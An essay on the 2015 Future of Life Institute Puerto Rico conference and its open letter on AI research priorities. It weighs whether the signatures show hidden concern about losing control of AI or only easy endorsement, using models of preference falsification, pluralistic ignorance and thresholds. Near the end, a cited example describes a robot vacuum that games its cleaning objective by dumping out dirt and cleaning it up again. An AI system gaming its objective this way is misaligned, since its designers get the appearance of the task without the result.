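# The 2015 Puerto Rico AI Conference and Open Letter: Hidden Concern or Easy Endorsement?

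## The two meetings, the open letter and the dispute over what they show

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it brought several dozen artificial intelligence researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico. A week later it published "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter" (the 2015 letter). The signers, who included some of the best-known scientists in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), recommended more research on keeping AI systems reliable and useful to society. FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants adopted 23 principles for AI research (the Asilomar principles), which thousands of people also signed.

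Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from the signatures. Some think that many researchers already feared loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them, but kept quiet until a respectable venue appeared. Others reply that the texts were so mild that almost anyone in the field could sign them.

### The worry before 2015, and the charge of herding

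Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised worries about AI in the mid-twentieth century, but few people worked on the problem before the 2010s. Grace, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, recalls about twenty people around the South Bay in California who cared about it in 2009, with many more commenting on the relevant blogs. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, recalled that around 2007 most people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in the risk. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, people objected instead that no real expert in the field was. A letter signed by real experts would answer that objection, which is largely why people have cared so much about what the signatures mean.

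*Diary of a Doomer* (Krueger 2026) describes the view from inside a laboratory. David Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the few groups then working on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He reports that mostly they had not thought about it. When he told labmates over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were mad. The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, and Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a newspaper article on the same subject. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but that did not help much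 in Krueger's circle, because deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as belonging to the older, pre-learning school.

Researchers who took the danger seriously came to attribute this reception to herding. They argued that their colleagues dismissed the worry because everyone around them did, without assessing it for themselves. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) attributes the dismissal mainly to "cultural and historical" causes. He writes that by 2012, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant and frightened by science fiction, although in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments either.

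In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different account of the social pressure. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied AI risk since long before FLI existed. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky's interpretation is that people hide their alarm to avoid looking foolish, and mistake other people's hidden alarm for calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. A fire alarm ends it by creating common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and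 so on), so people can walk out without losing face. Grace (2021) restates the essay's thesis as the claim that no future development in AI will make it common knowledge that alarm is socially acceptable rather than embarrassing. Yudkowsky had by then attended both FLI meetings and signed the 2015 letter, so he evidently did not think that the meetings or the letter had created that common knowledge.

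The two accounts disagree about whether researchers were already worried. Krueger's labmates had never become worried, whereas the students in the smoke were uneasy and hid it. A respectable letter would bring out an existing concern only if AI researchers were like those students.

A simpler explanation is that researchers thought human-level AI was too remote to worry about. Andrew Ng, then one of the most prominent people in deep learning, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger and Yudkowsky both believe the danger is real, so they need to explain why the experts disagree, and herding is a convenient explanation. It may still be true, but neither man's testimony is enough to settle the question.

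### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI called its first meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Participants arrived on 2 January 2015 and left on 5 January. The conference page, Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), credits Jaan Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University institute, with funding and organisational support. A Cambridge blog post, CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, names only Tallinn as the funder. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had co-founded both FLI and CSER, so the money came from someone who already thought the subject mattered.

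The scientific organising committee was closer to the mainstream of AI. Nine of its eleven members came from the field, including Russell, the three founders of the London company DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

The press reported about 70 attendees. The official participant list, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, has 77 biographies, and the caption of the group photograph names 79 people. Seventy-two names appear in both, making 84 people in total. The press figure is therefore a little low, although some of the 84 may have been staff or companions, and a few people on the list may not have attended.

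The guests included leading machine learning researchers such as Richard Sutton, Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Ilya Sutskever, along with economists, lawyers, physicists, investors, Google's general counsel and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. About twenty of the 77 people on the participant list belonged to FLI, CSER, MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, all of which already worked on risks of this kind. The guests were not a random sample of the field, since organisers choose people who they think will find a meeting worthwhile, and people with no patience for a subject tend to decline.

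Loss of control took up only part of the programme. After a morning of overview talks, the participants spent one session on the economic effects of automation, another on how and when people might create human-level AI, and a last one on law and ethics. The session on human-level AI explicitly left questions about machine goals for that afternoon, when Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve AI systems. Yudkowsky, Vinge, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on the panel.

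FLI admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. The organisers said that, to encourage candour, nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. A researcher who had kept a worry private could voice it there at little risk. But outsiders trying to find out what the participants believed have no transcript, only the slides that speakers agreed to post and what people chose to say afterwards.

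### The signatures

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports over 70 signers, roughly as many people as attended the meeting. FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), has the same date. A day later, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported more than 150, and on 14 January the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds. By 18 January there were more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The total therefore passed 1,000 within about a week of publication, most likely between the 14th and the 18th.

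More than a third of all the signatures came in the first week, and signing then slowed. *AI Magazine*, the journal of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reprinted the letter on 31 December 2015 under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. An editor's note put the number of signers at nearly 7,000 by press time. In 2026 the counter on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), stood at 11,251, though an older sentence below it still put the total at over 8,000.

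That page is also dated 28 October 2015, but the letter came out months earlier. January notices by CSER and FLI, and a week of newspaper coverage, confirm this. FLI's page on the Puerto Rico conference has a similar error. It is dated 12 October 2015, nine months after the conference ended.

The letter mattered because of the names near the top of the list. Whatever it showed, nobody could still say that only outsiders had signed such a statement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three scientists most closely associated with deep learning, all signed. So did Sutskever, Norvig, Mitchell, Horvitz, the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Dietterich, who signed second, was the sitting president of AAAI, and three of its former presidents also signed.

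Several of these signatories had not been in San Juan. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Norvig, Horvitz and Etzioni appear neither on the participant list nor in the photograph, although Norvig and Horvitz had helped to organise the meeting. So Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, the three most famous machine learning researchers to sign, cannot have done so as a result of three days of frank talk there. If the order of names reflects the order of signing, they did not follow a crowd of thousands either. The editor's note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* introduces the earliest signers "in order", and LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are eleventh to thirteenth. This is weak evidence, however, because the list starts with AI professors, followed by entrepreneurs and then philosophers, which looks deliberately arranged.

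Most of the 11,251 signers are almost certainly not AI researchers. The same editor's note lists their self-described occupations, which range from computer scientist and statistician to journalist, artist, filmmaker and health-care professional. At most 84 people attended the meeting, so fewer than one signer in a hundred can have taken part in it. The total measures how widely the letter spread, but any argument about the field has to rest on the much smaller number of signers who worked in it.

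### Musk's pledge and the Asilomar meeting

On 15 January 2015, while the letter was still gathering signatures, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide programme of research grants. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. Musk gave the signatures as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he added that he agreed with them. But Musk had already called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in October 2014, three months before the letter. He was using the researchers' authority to support a view that he already held and that the letter did not state.

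FLI met again two years later. The grant recipients held a workshop first, and the main conference followed on 5–8 January 2017 (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines (a research centre directed by Tomaso Poggio of MIT) and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The meeting was about twice the size of the first, with more than 150 people listed as attending. LeCun, Bengio, Norvig, Etzioni and Ng came this time. The organisers again restricted what attendees could share outside the meeting, under a rule they called the "FrieNDA", and posted talks only with the speaker's approval. A session entitled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" replaced the one on the intelligence explosion.

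The Asilomar principles drew 5,720 signers, of whom FLI listed 1,797 (31%) as AI or robotics researchers. FLI has given no such breakdown for the 2015 letter. If the share was similar, roughly 3,500 of its 11,251 signers would be researchers, but this is only a guess, since the two texts may have reached different groups of people.

### The letter as evidence of what researchers think

People soon cited the signatures in arguments. In December 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a report that attributed talk of danger from AI to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, said it was bizarre to call the people behind the beneficial-AI agenda detractors of AI, given that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed that agenda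 in two open letters. The second letter, from the summer of 2015, opposed offensive autonomous weapons.

This works as an answer to Atkinson. He had said that the people promoting such research were hostile to AI, and a long list of people who build AI is a good rebuttal even if none of them is worried. "Thousands" is plausible too, though hard to verify. If the Asilomar share applied, about 2,200 of that month's nearly 7,000 signers would be researchers. But the fact that thousands of researchers endorsed this agenda would not show that thousands feared loss of control. Russell and Tegmark did not explicitly make that inference, but the reply set the endorsement beside Turing's and Wiener's warnings about superhuman machines, and a reader could easily mistake it for a similar warning.

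They also wrote in their reply that Atkinson seemed to suggest AI researchers should hide potential risks rather than endanger their funding. If researchers felt any such pressure, some of them had a reason to keep their worries private, and their silence before 2015 would be weak evidence that they were unconcerned.

Other readers in 2015 thought the letter much tamer than the uses people made of it. The Register found its tone "considerably more upbeat" than the warnings of Hawking and Musk. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked journalists for turning it into one more doomsday story. Alexander, who sided with the worried, observed in a passage that FLI republished as *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) that sceptics and believers both thought a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody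 should panic or ban AI research, though they put the two points in opposite order. In a closing comment, FLI called it encouraging that there was so little controversy. The agreement also means that people from both camps could sign a letter recommending only research without showing which camp they belonged to. Bengio signed, and by Krueger's account was playing down the danger on Canadian radio at about the same time.

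A researcher might have signed the letter out of latent concern, a worry about loss of control that they already held but had not voiced. Or the signature might have been a shallow endorsement, given without that worry because the text was agreeable and signing was easy. There were surely signers of both kinds, and the dispute is about how many researchers were of each kind. Because it concerns their beliefs and motives, settling it would not show whether the danger is real. Researchers could have signed without worrying about a real danger, or worried privately about one that does not exist.

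## What a signature can and cannot reveal about private belief

Economists and social psychologists have long studied how well public acts reflect private views, mostly in settings far from AI, such as revolutions and student drinking. Their work shows how members of a profession could hide a worry without realizing that their colleagues shared it, and how thousands of people could sign the same letter even if few of them had been hiding anything.

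### Hiding a view and misjudging other people's

The economist Timur Kuran set out to explain why revolutions surprise everyone and afterwards look inevitable. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran (1989) explains in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. The private view is what a person would express in a secret ballot.

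Each person in Kuran's model has two motives. People gain standing by siding with a camp, and gain more the larger the camp is. They also value their integrity, and lose more of it the further their public position lies from their private one. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (keep the old order) to 1 (replace it), and let S be the share of people whom that person expects to back the opposition. The person sides with the opposition when

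R₁(S) + N(x) > R₀(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here R₁ is the reputational reward for backing the opposition, R₀ is the reputational reward for backing the government, and N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly. A higher x or S makes joining the opposition more attractive, so the more strongly people oppose the regime, the earlier they switch.

In one of Kuran's numerical cases, a fifth of the population wants the new order without reservation, but nobody says so because everyone expects to be alone. If something led people to expect that more than 15% would join, expected support would keep rising until everyone had joined, including those who still preferred the old order. Kuran calls this a latent bandwagon. The crowds that marched against the Shah included many people who had done well under him and stood to lose a great deal from clerical rule.

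People who believe in latent concern tell much the same story about AI, with the 2015 letter as the spark. The fit is imperfect because Kuran's citizens have to back one side or the other. A worried scientist could hide a belief without misstating it, by talking about image recognition and not mentioning superhuman machines. Only a worried scientist who joined in the jokes about killer robots would have falsified a belief. A secret ballot also presupposes that the voter has an opinion, but most of Krueger's labmates in Montreal had not thought about the question, so they had no view to hide.

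Kuran's theory is mainly about what people say, while pluralistic ignorance is about how they perceive each other's views, which psychologists call second-order belief. In a 1993 paper, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller demonstrated pluralistic ignorance by asking students from all four college years how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student and their own friends were. The students rated themselves less comfortable than both the average student and their friends, according to the summary in Schroeder and Prentice's *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998). A cross-section of students cannot be less comfortable than the average student, so they were misjudging one another. They also overestimated how uniform other students' views were.

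Prentice and Miller found that, over time, male students moved their private attitudes towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. If the same thing happened in AI, a researcher who felt uneasy in 2005 and heard only confidence from colleagues might have been sincerely unworried by 2015, rather than hiding a concern.

In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, a review of the literature, Dale Miller (2023) writes that people in a large group judge the rest by its most visible members, who are often unrepresentative. In a small group, people can see everyone but misread what they see, as Yudkowsky thought they did in the smoke-filled room experiment. In another experiment, confused participants who had not asked for help said they feared embarrassment, but assumed the others had kept quiet because they understood. People could easily make the same mistake in a research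 seminar.

Still, we can't assume that AI researchers made this mistake. Miller reports that people are, in the aggregate, very good at estimating what their peers believe and do, so any claim of a large error needs evidence. Errors can also run in the opposite direction, making a view seem more common than it is. At Vassar College, around 1970, students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and teachers were also the most outspoken. A few vocal worriers, or a famous letter, could similarly make a profession look more worried than it is.

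### What happens when people learn what others think

If pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet, then telling them what others actually believe should change how they act, even without a new argument. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives could.

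The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. They told a random half the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app.

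Among the men who had not learned the number, 23% chose the app, compared with 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely than the other wives to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, against 6%) and to have had an interview (about 6%, against 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

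This is good evidence that people can keep a majority opinion to themselves, and that learning what others think can lead them to express it. But that conclusion required measurements that a list of signatures doesn't provide. The researchers asked the same men for their own view and for their guess about others, and checked whether the anonymous answers were honest. In a national survey, they gave half the respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell whether a given man supported women working. This method put support at 80%, compared with 82% when they asked directly.

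Even so, the researchers could not fully tell whether hearing that most neighbours approved freed a man to act on his own view or changed that view. Bursztyn and colleagues favour the first explanation because nearly all the men already approved, but they did not ask for the men's opinions again afterwards. Among the 65 who had been opposed, sign-ups rose by about 11 percentage points, which could reflect persuasion, concern for appearances or, in so small a group, chance. Similarly, an AI researcher who signed the 2015 letter after seeing Hinton's name on it could have felt freer to express an existing view or been persuaded to adopt a new one.

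How much hidden agreement a survey finds also depends on the question. *Misperceived Social Norms* asked the mild question of whether women should be "allowed" to work. A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation on questions taken from the earlier study, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. People who hide their support for a mild statement do not necessarily hide support for a stronger one on the same subject. Similarly, a researcher could have privately favoured work on the safety of AI systems without fearing loss of control.

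### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that we cannot infer what individuals believe from what a crowd does, even if everyone in it acts rationally. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the model fits any choice between two options whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others choose the same, such as whether to speak up about an unpopular worry.

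If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey to detect. The person with threshold 0 still speaks, but everyone else is now waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows and the total stays at one.

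The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are r or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops where F(r) = r. The result depends on the exact shape of F, particularly on whether it has a gap near the bottom. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting on the two crowds: the full riot would be the work of radicals, and the other a single troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens looked on. The two crowds are almost the same people.

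If people were silent about AI before 2015, we could infer little from their silence about how many were worried. The ninety-nine quiet people in the second crowd might all be worried, or none of them might be. A large, sudden increase in statements also need not mean that anyone's beliefs changed, because replacing one person near the bottom of the distribution can produce it.

The flood does not show that everyone had been worried all along, either. A person's threshold reflects all their reasons for and against speaking, and private belief is only one of them. Someone with a threshold of 99 may care nothing about the matter and speak only because silence has become conspicuous. Granovetter similarly notes that people with the same threshold need not agree politically. On this account, people who act first reveal more about themselves than those who act last. The early signatures on the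 2015 letter would then be more informative, provided that signing early took some nerve. If the text was mild enough, nearly everyone's threshold for signing it may have been close to zero.

Organisers can also overcome a gap in the thresholds. Suppose that in the second crowd, the person with threshold 0 and one of the two people with threshold 2 agree beforehand to speak together. Two speakers are enough for the other person with threshold 2, three for the next person, and so on until everyone in the square has joined in. Collecting names before publishing a letter has the same effect. The 2015 letter already had dozens of signatures when it came out, so its first readers did not have to wonder whether anyone else would sign.

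### Why a meeting differs from private conversations

In Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, each person can see how many others have spoken. Before 2015, AI researchers relied mostly on private conversations to learn what their colleagues thought, and such conversations can spread a fact without giving people the confidence to act on it.

Suppose three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chen, are each worried about AI. Each would raise the matter at a department meeting, but only if sure that the other two would back them up. Each pair shares their worries over lunch, and neither person tells the absent colleague about it. Afterwards, each of them knows that all three are worried. But Ana does not know that Ben and Chen have talked. For all Ana knows, Ben thinks Chen is unconcerned, in which case Ben will keep quiet. So Ana keeps quiet too, and Ben and Chen do the same for the same reason.

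One lunch for all three would have solved the problem by making their worry common knowledge, since each would have heard the others and seen them listening. Common knowledge matters when people will act only if they can count on others to act with them. A conference session can create it for a whole room, but in San Juan the Chatham House Rule kept whatever common knowledge the sessions created mostly among the attendees.

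The letter reached a far larger public than the conference but established less as common knowledge. Readers learned that eminent researchers supported research on making AI robust and beneficial, and knew that other readers had learned it too. They still had to guess whether those researchers feared loss of control. The letter could still have made that fear easier to voice, because a researcher could now present it as part of a respectable research agenda.

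Schroeder and Prentice studied 452 new students at Princeton who took part in one of two kinds of group discussion about alcohol during the first week of classes. One kind presented the evidence that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking and encouraged the students to talk about it. The other dealt with responsible personal decisions. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the other students. Other results suggested that the discussion had weakened the pressure to conform, and Miller adds that it helped most with students who were highly vulnerable to social influence. The students reported their own drinking, so the effect on their actual drinking is less certain.

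The Saudi experiment shows that common knowledge is not always necessary. Only half of the men in the study learned what their neighbours thought, so a man who learned it had little reason to assume that the man next to him knew it too. Many acted on it anyway. But a man can sign his wife up for an app whether or not other men do the same. A researcher deciding whether to risk their reputation on an unpopular worry depends more on what colleagues will do.

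Miller points out that people who learn that most others agree with them may remain just as afraid of the few who do not. In one study, men who learned that their peers approved of supporting women still did not step in when someone treated a woman in a sexist way, though seeing another man step in appeared to make them far more comfortable. For a young researcher, one hostile grant reviewer may matter more than many sympathetic colleagues, so even a completely successful meeting could leave some worried people silent.

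### How much a mild text reveals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing and makes no commitment by saying it. Cheap talk can still be informative. You can take a stranger's directions to the station seriously, for example, if the stranger has no reason to mislead you. But cheap talk is a poor guide to what people believe when those with different beliefs have the same reason to say the same thing.

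A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice people with one belief will make and people with another will not. The Saudi experiment included a small example, because a man had to give up a gift card to sign his wife up. A flight to Puerto Rico costs money, but it does little to distinguish people who are worried about AI from people who are not, because a few days there in January with interesting company appeal to the unworried almost as much. Moving one's research to an unfashionable problem or publicly contradicting one's employer distinguishes the two groups better.

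Signing a letter is quick, and the main risk is being associated with what it says, so the wording matters. Krueger's experience suggests that a deep learning researcher who signed a warning about human extinction in 2015 would have risked ridicule. Signing a recommendation for more research on reliable and useful AI carried much less of that risk. An unworried researcher could also sign it with little loss of integrity, in Kuran's sense, because they could sincerely agree with it.

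Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Write W for "this researcher is worried about loss of control" and S for "this researcher signed". Then

P(W | S) = P(S | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(S | W) × P(W) + P(S | not W) × P(not W)]

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 researchers were already worried before they saw an open letter. If the letter is mild, 80% of the worried researchers and 50% of the unworried ones sign it. That gives 160 worried signers and 400 unworried ones, so about 29% of signers were already worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers. If the letter is stark, 50% of the worried researchers and 2% of the unworried ones sign it. That gives 100 worried signers and 16 unworried ones, so the share of signers who were already worried rises to about 86%.

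The mild text collects nearly five times as many names, but each name is much weaker evidence of worry. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the signing rates of worried and unworried people, which is 1.6 for the mild text and 25 for the stark one. A longer list does not make up for a low ratio. For example, if famous names at the top drew in more people from both groups, so that 90% of the worried and 75% of the unworried signed, the list would grow but the chance that any one signer was worried would fall to about 23%.

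With the same invented numbers, refusing to sign the mild text would reveal more about a person's beliefs than signing it, because only 40 of the 440 people who did not sign, or about 9%, would be worried. But a missing name is weak evidence of a refusal, since many researchers may never have seen the letter.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially thought half the field was worried would put the chance that a signer of the mild text was worried at about 62%. Two people can therefore agree about how mild the text is and still disagree about whether a signer was probably worried, mostly because they held different beliefs before the letter appeared. How mild the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles were depends on their wording.

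### Four explanations of a signature

Persuasion is another possible explanation, besides latent concern and shallow endorsement. A researcher might have arrived in San Juan unworried and left worried after hearing good arguments, in which case the worry was new rather than latent. Few of the signers had been at the meeting, so persuasion there can directly account for only a small part of the list, though people who attended could have persuaded colleagues at home.

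Researchers may also have signed out of self-interest. After months of headlines about Hawking and Musk, a letter in which AI researchers promised to look after society was useful publicity for the field, whatever its signers thought of the danger. Some may also have hoped for grants. Musk's pledge came a few days after the letter, so this hope can explain the first signatures only if those signers had heard about the money in advance. It more easily explains signatures from the following weeks.

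The four explanations lead to different expectations about what else one should find.

| Explanation | Signers' stated reasons | Anonymous surveys | Second-order beliefs | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent concern | An old worry, ideally with traces from before 2015 | Much worry already before the letter, with little change after it | Researchers underestimate colleagues' worry before the letter, and less so after it | More open discussion; some sign starker texts or change their research |
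| Shallow endorsement | The text was sensible and the research useful | Little worry before or after | No hidden worry for colleagues to miss; they may overestimate it after the letter | Work goes on as before; few sign starker texts |
| Persuasion at the meeting | A particular talk, argument or conversation | Worry rises after January 2015 among those who attended | No particular error beforehand | Changes in research or public statements begin soon after the meeting |
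| Interest | The field's image or funding, if signers are candid | Signers no more worried than comparable colleagues | No clear prediction | Grant applications and public relations; enthusiasm fades with the money or the bad press |

All of these tests are imperfect. Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to distort. Kuran observes that after a revolution many people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, and that after elections more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. A researcher who says today that they were worried in 2010 may be right, but a private email from 2010 would be better evidence. People also tend to leave selfish motives out of their memoirs.

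Anonymous surveys remove most of the reason to pretend, but their date matters. A 2016 survey that found widespread worry could not show whether the worry predated the letter. Later conduct has the same weakness, since someone who signed a stark warning in 2023 because of that year's AI systems may have been calm in 2015. Continuing with ordinary research is also ambiguous, because a worried researcher may need the salary and not know how to make AI safer.

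The explanations can all be true of different people, and more than one can be true of the same person. The signatories could have included a theorist who had worried since reading Vinge as a student, a roboticist tired of questions about the Terminator, and a professor who just thought the letter reasonable. Someone with a vague unease might have heard Russell put it into words in San Juan, become seriously worried, and applied for a grant the following month.

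## What the letter and the principles asked signers to accept

### The letter

The 2015 letter is about 400 words long, and much of it describes the state of the field. Signers accept that researchers have spent some twenty years building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive and act in some environment, and that methods drawn from statistics and economics have brought successes in speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. They also accept that once an ability is worth money, small improvements attract investment, which pays for further improvements. Few people in AI would have disputed any of this in 2015.

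The letter then claims a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. It gives no dates, so a researcher who expected human-level AI in 2030 could sign, and so could one who expected it in 2300 or never. Even someone who thought an intelligence explosion impossible could accept the word "steadily."

Signers also accept that the potential benefits are huge, because everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, which AI tools may magnify. The letter mentions the end of disease and poverty. It says it is important to research how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but it names no pitfall. Readers could take the phrase to mean unemployment, a fatal crash of a self-driving car or human extinction.

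The letter ends by calling research on robust and beneficial AI "both important and timely", and adds that people can start on it today. Someone who agreed with Ng that worrying about superhuman machines was premature, like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, could still think this research timely. It includes law and economics, and courts and employers already had to deal with automation.

The text on the Future of Life Institute's page contains none of the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk" or "danger". "Control" occurs once, in "control theory", a branch of engineering. Signers agree that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is the closest the text comes to mentioning loss of control. Someone with Yudkowsky's views could read that as describing an unsolved problem on which human survival depends, while to an engineer working on speech recognition it means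 that the software should work.

One passage does ask for a change of attitude. The drafters observe that AI research has so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and they want researchers to work on the social benefits of AI as well. A scientist who thought the consequences of AI were not their responsibility would have had to disagree, as would someone who thought the field was not making progress. Neither opinion has much to do with whether a researcher worries about losing control of AI, so worried and unworried researchers who read the letter probably signed it at fairly similar rates.

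Journalists made the letter sound much more alarming than it was. Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, cited the headline "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Popular Science, however, called the letter "pretty bloodless". Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, said they had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. After Musk announced his pledge, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Even attentive readers could not tell from the letter how worried its organisers were.

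### The priorities document

Most of the letter appears nearly word for word on the first page of the priorities document, which Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Tegmark drafted for the Future of Life Institute. The remaining seven pages are far more explicit. One version of the document is dated 23 January 2015, twelve days after the letter came out, so the earliest signers may have seen a slightly different text.

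About half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" deals with short-term questions that people can think worthwhile without having an opinion about superhuman machines. On the economy, it calls for forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and when, and for research on policies such as a basic income. The legal questions include who should be liable for accidents. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the paper says, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. Other questions are whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how to protect privacy when AI can interpret emails and camera footage.

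The computer science comes under four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formally defined properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not also behave in unwanted ways.
- Security means preventing people from deliberately manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still correct the system after it has started to operate.

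Verification and validity are easy to confuse. Verification proves a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a correct proof can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ does not capture what people wanted. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers should have asked for a clean floor. The robot repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

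In the short-term part, control is mostly about vehicles and weapons, such as how a self-driving car should hand control back to its driver. Interest in this kind of safety was not new, and it evidently did not depend on having read Bostrom. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" quotes Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. Both men signed the letter.

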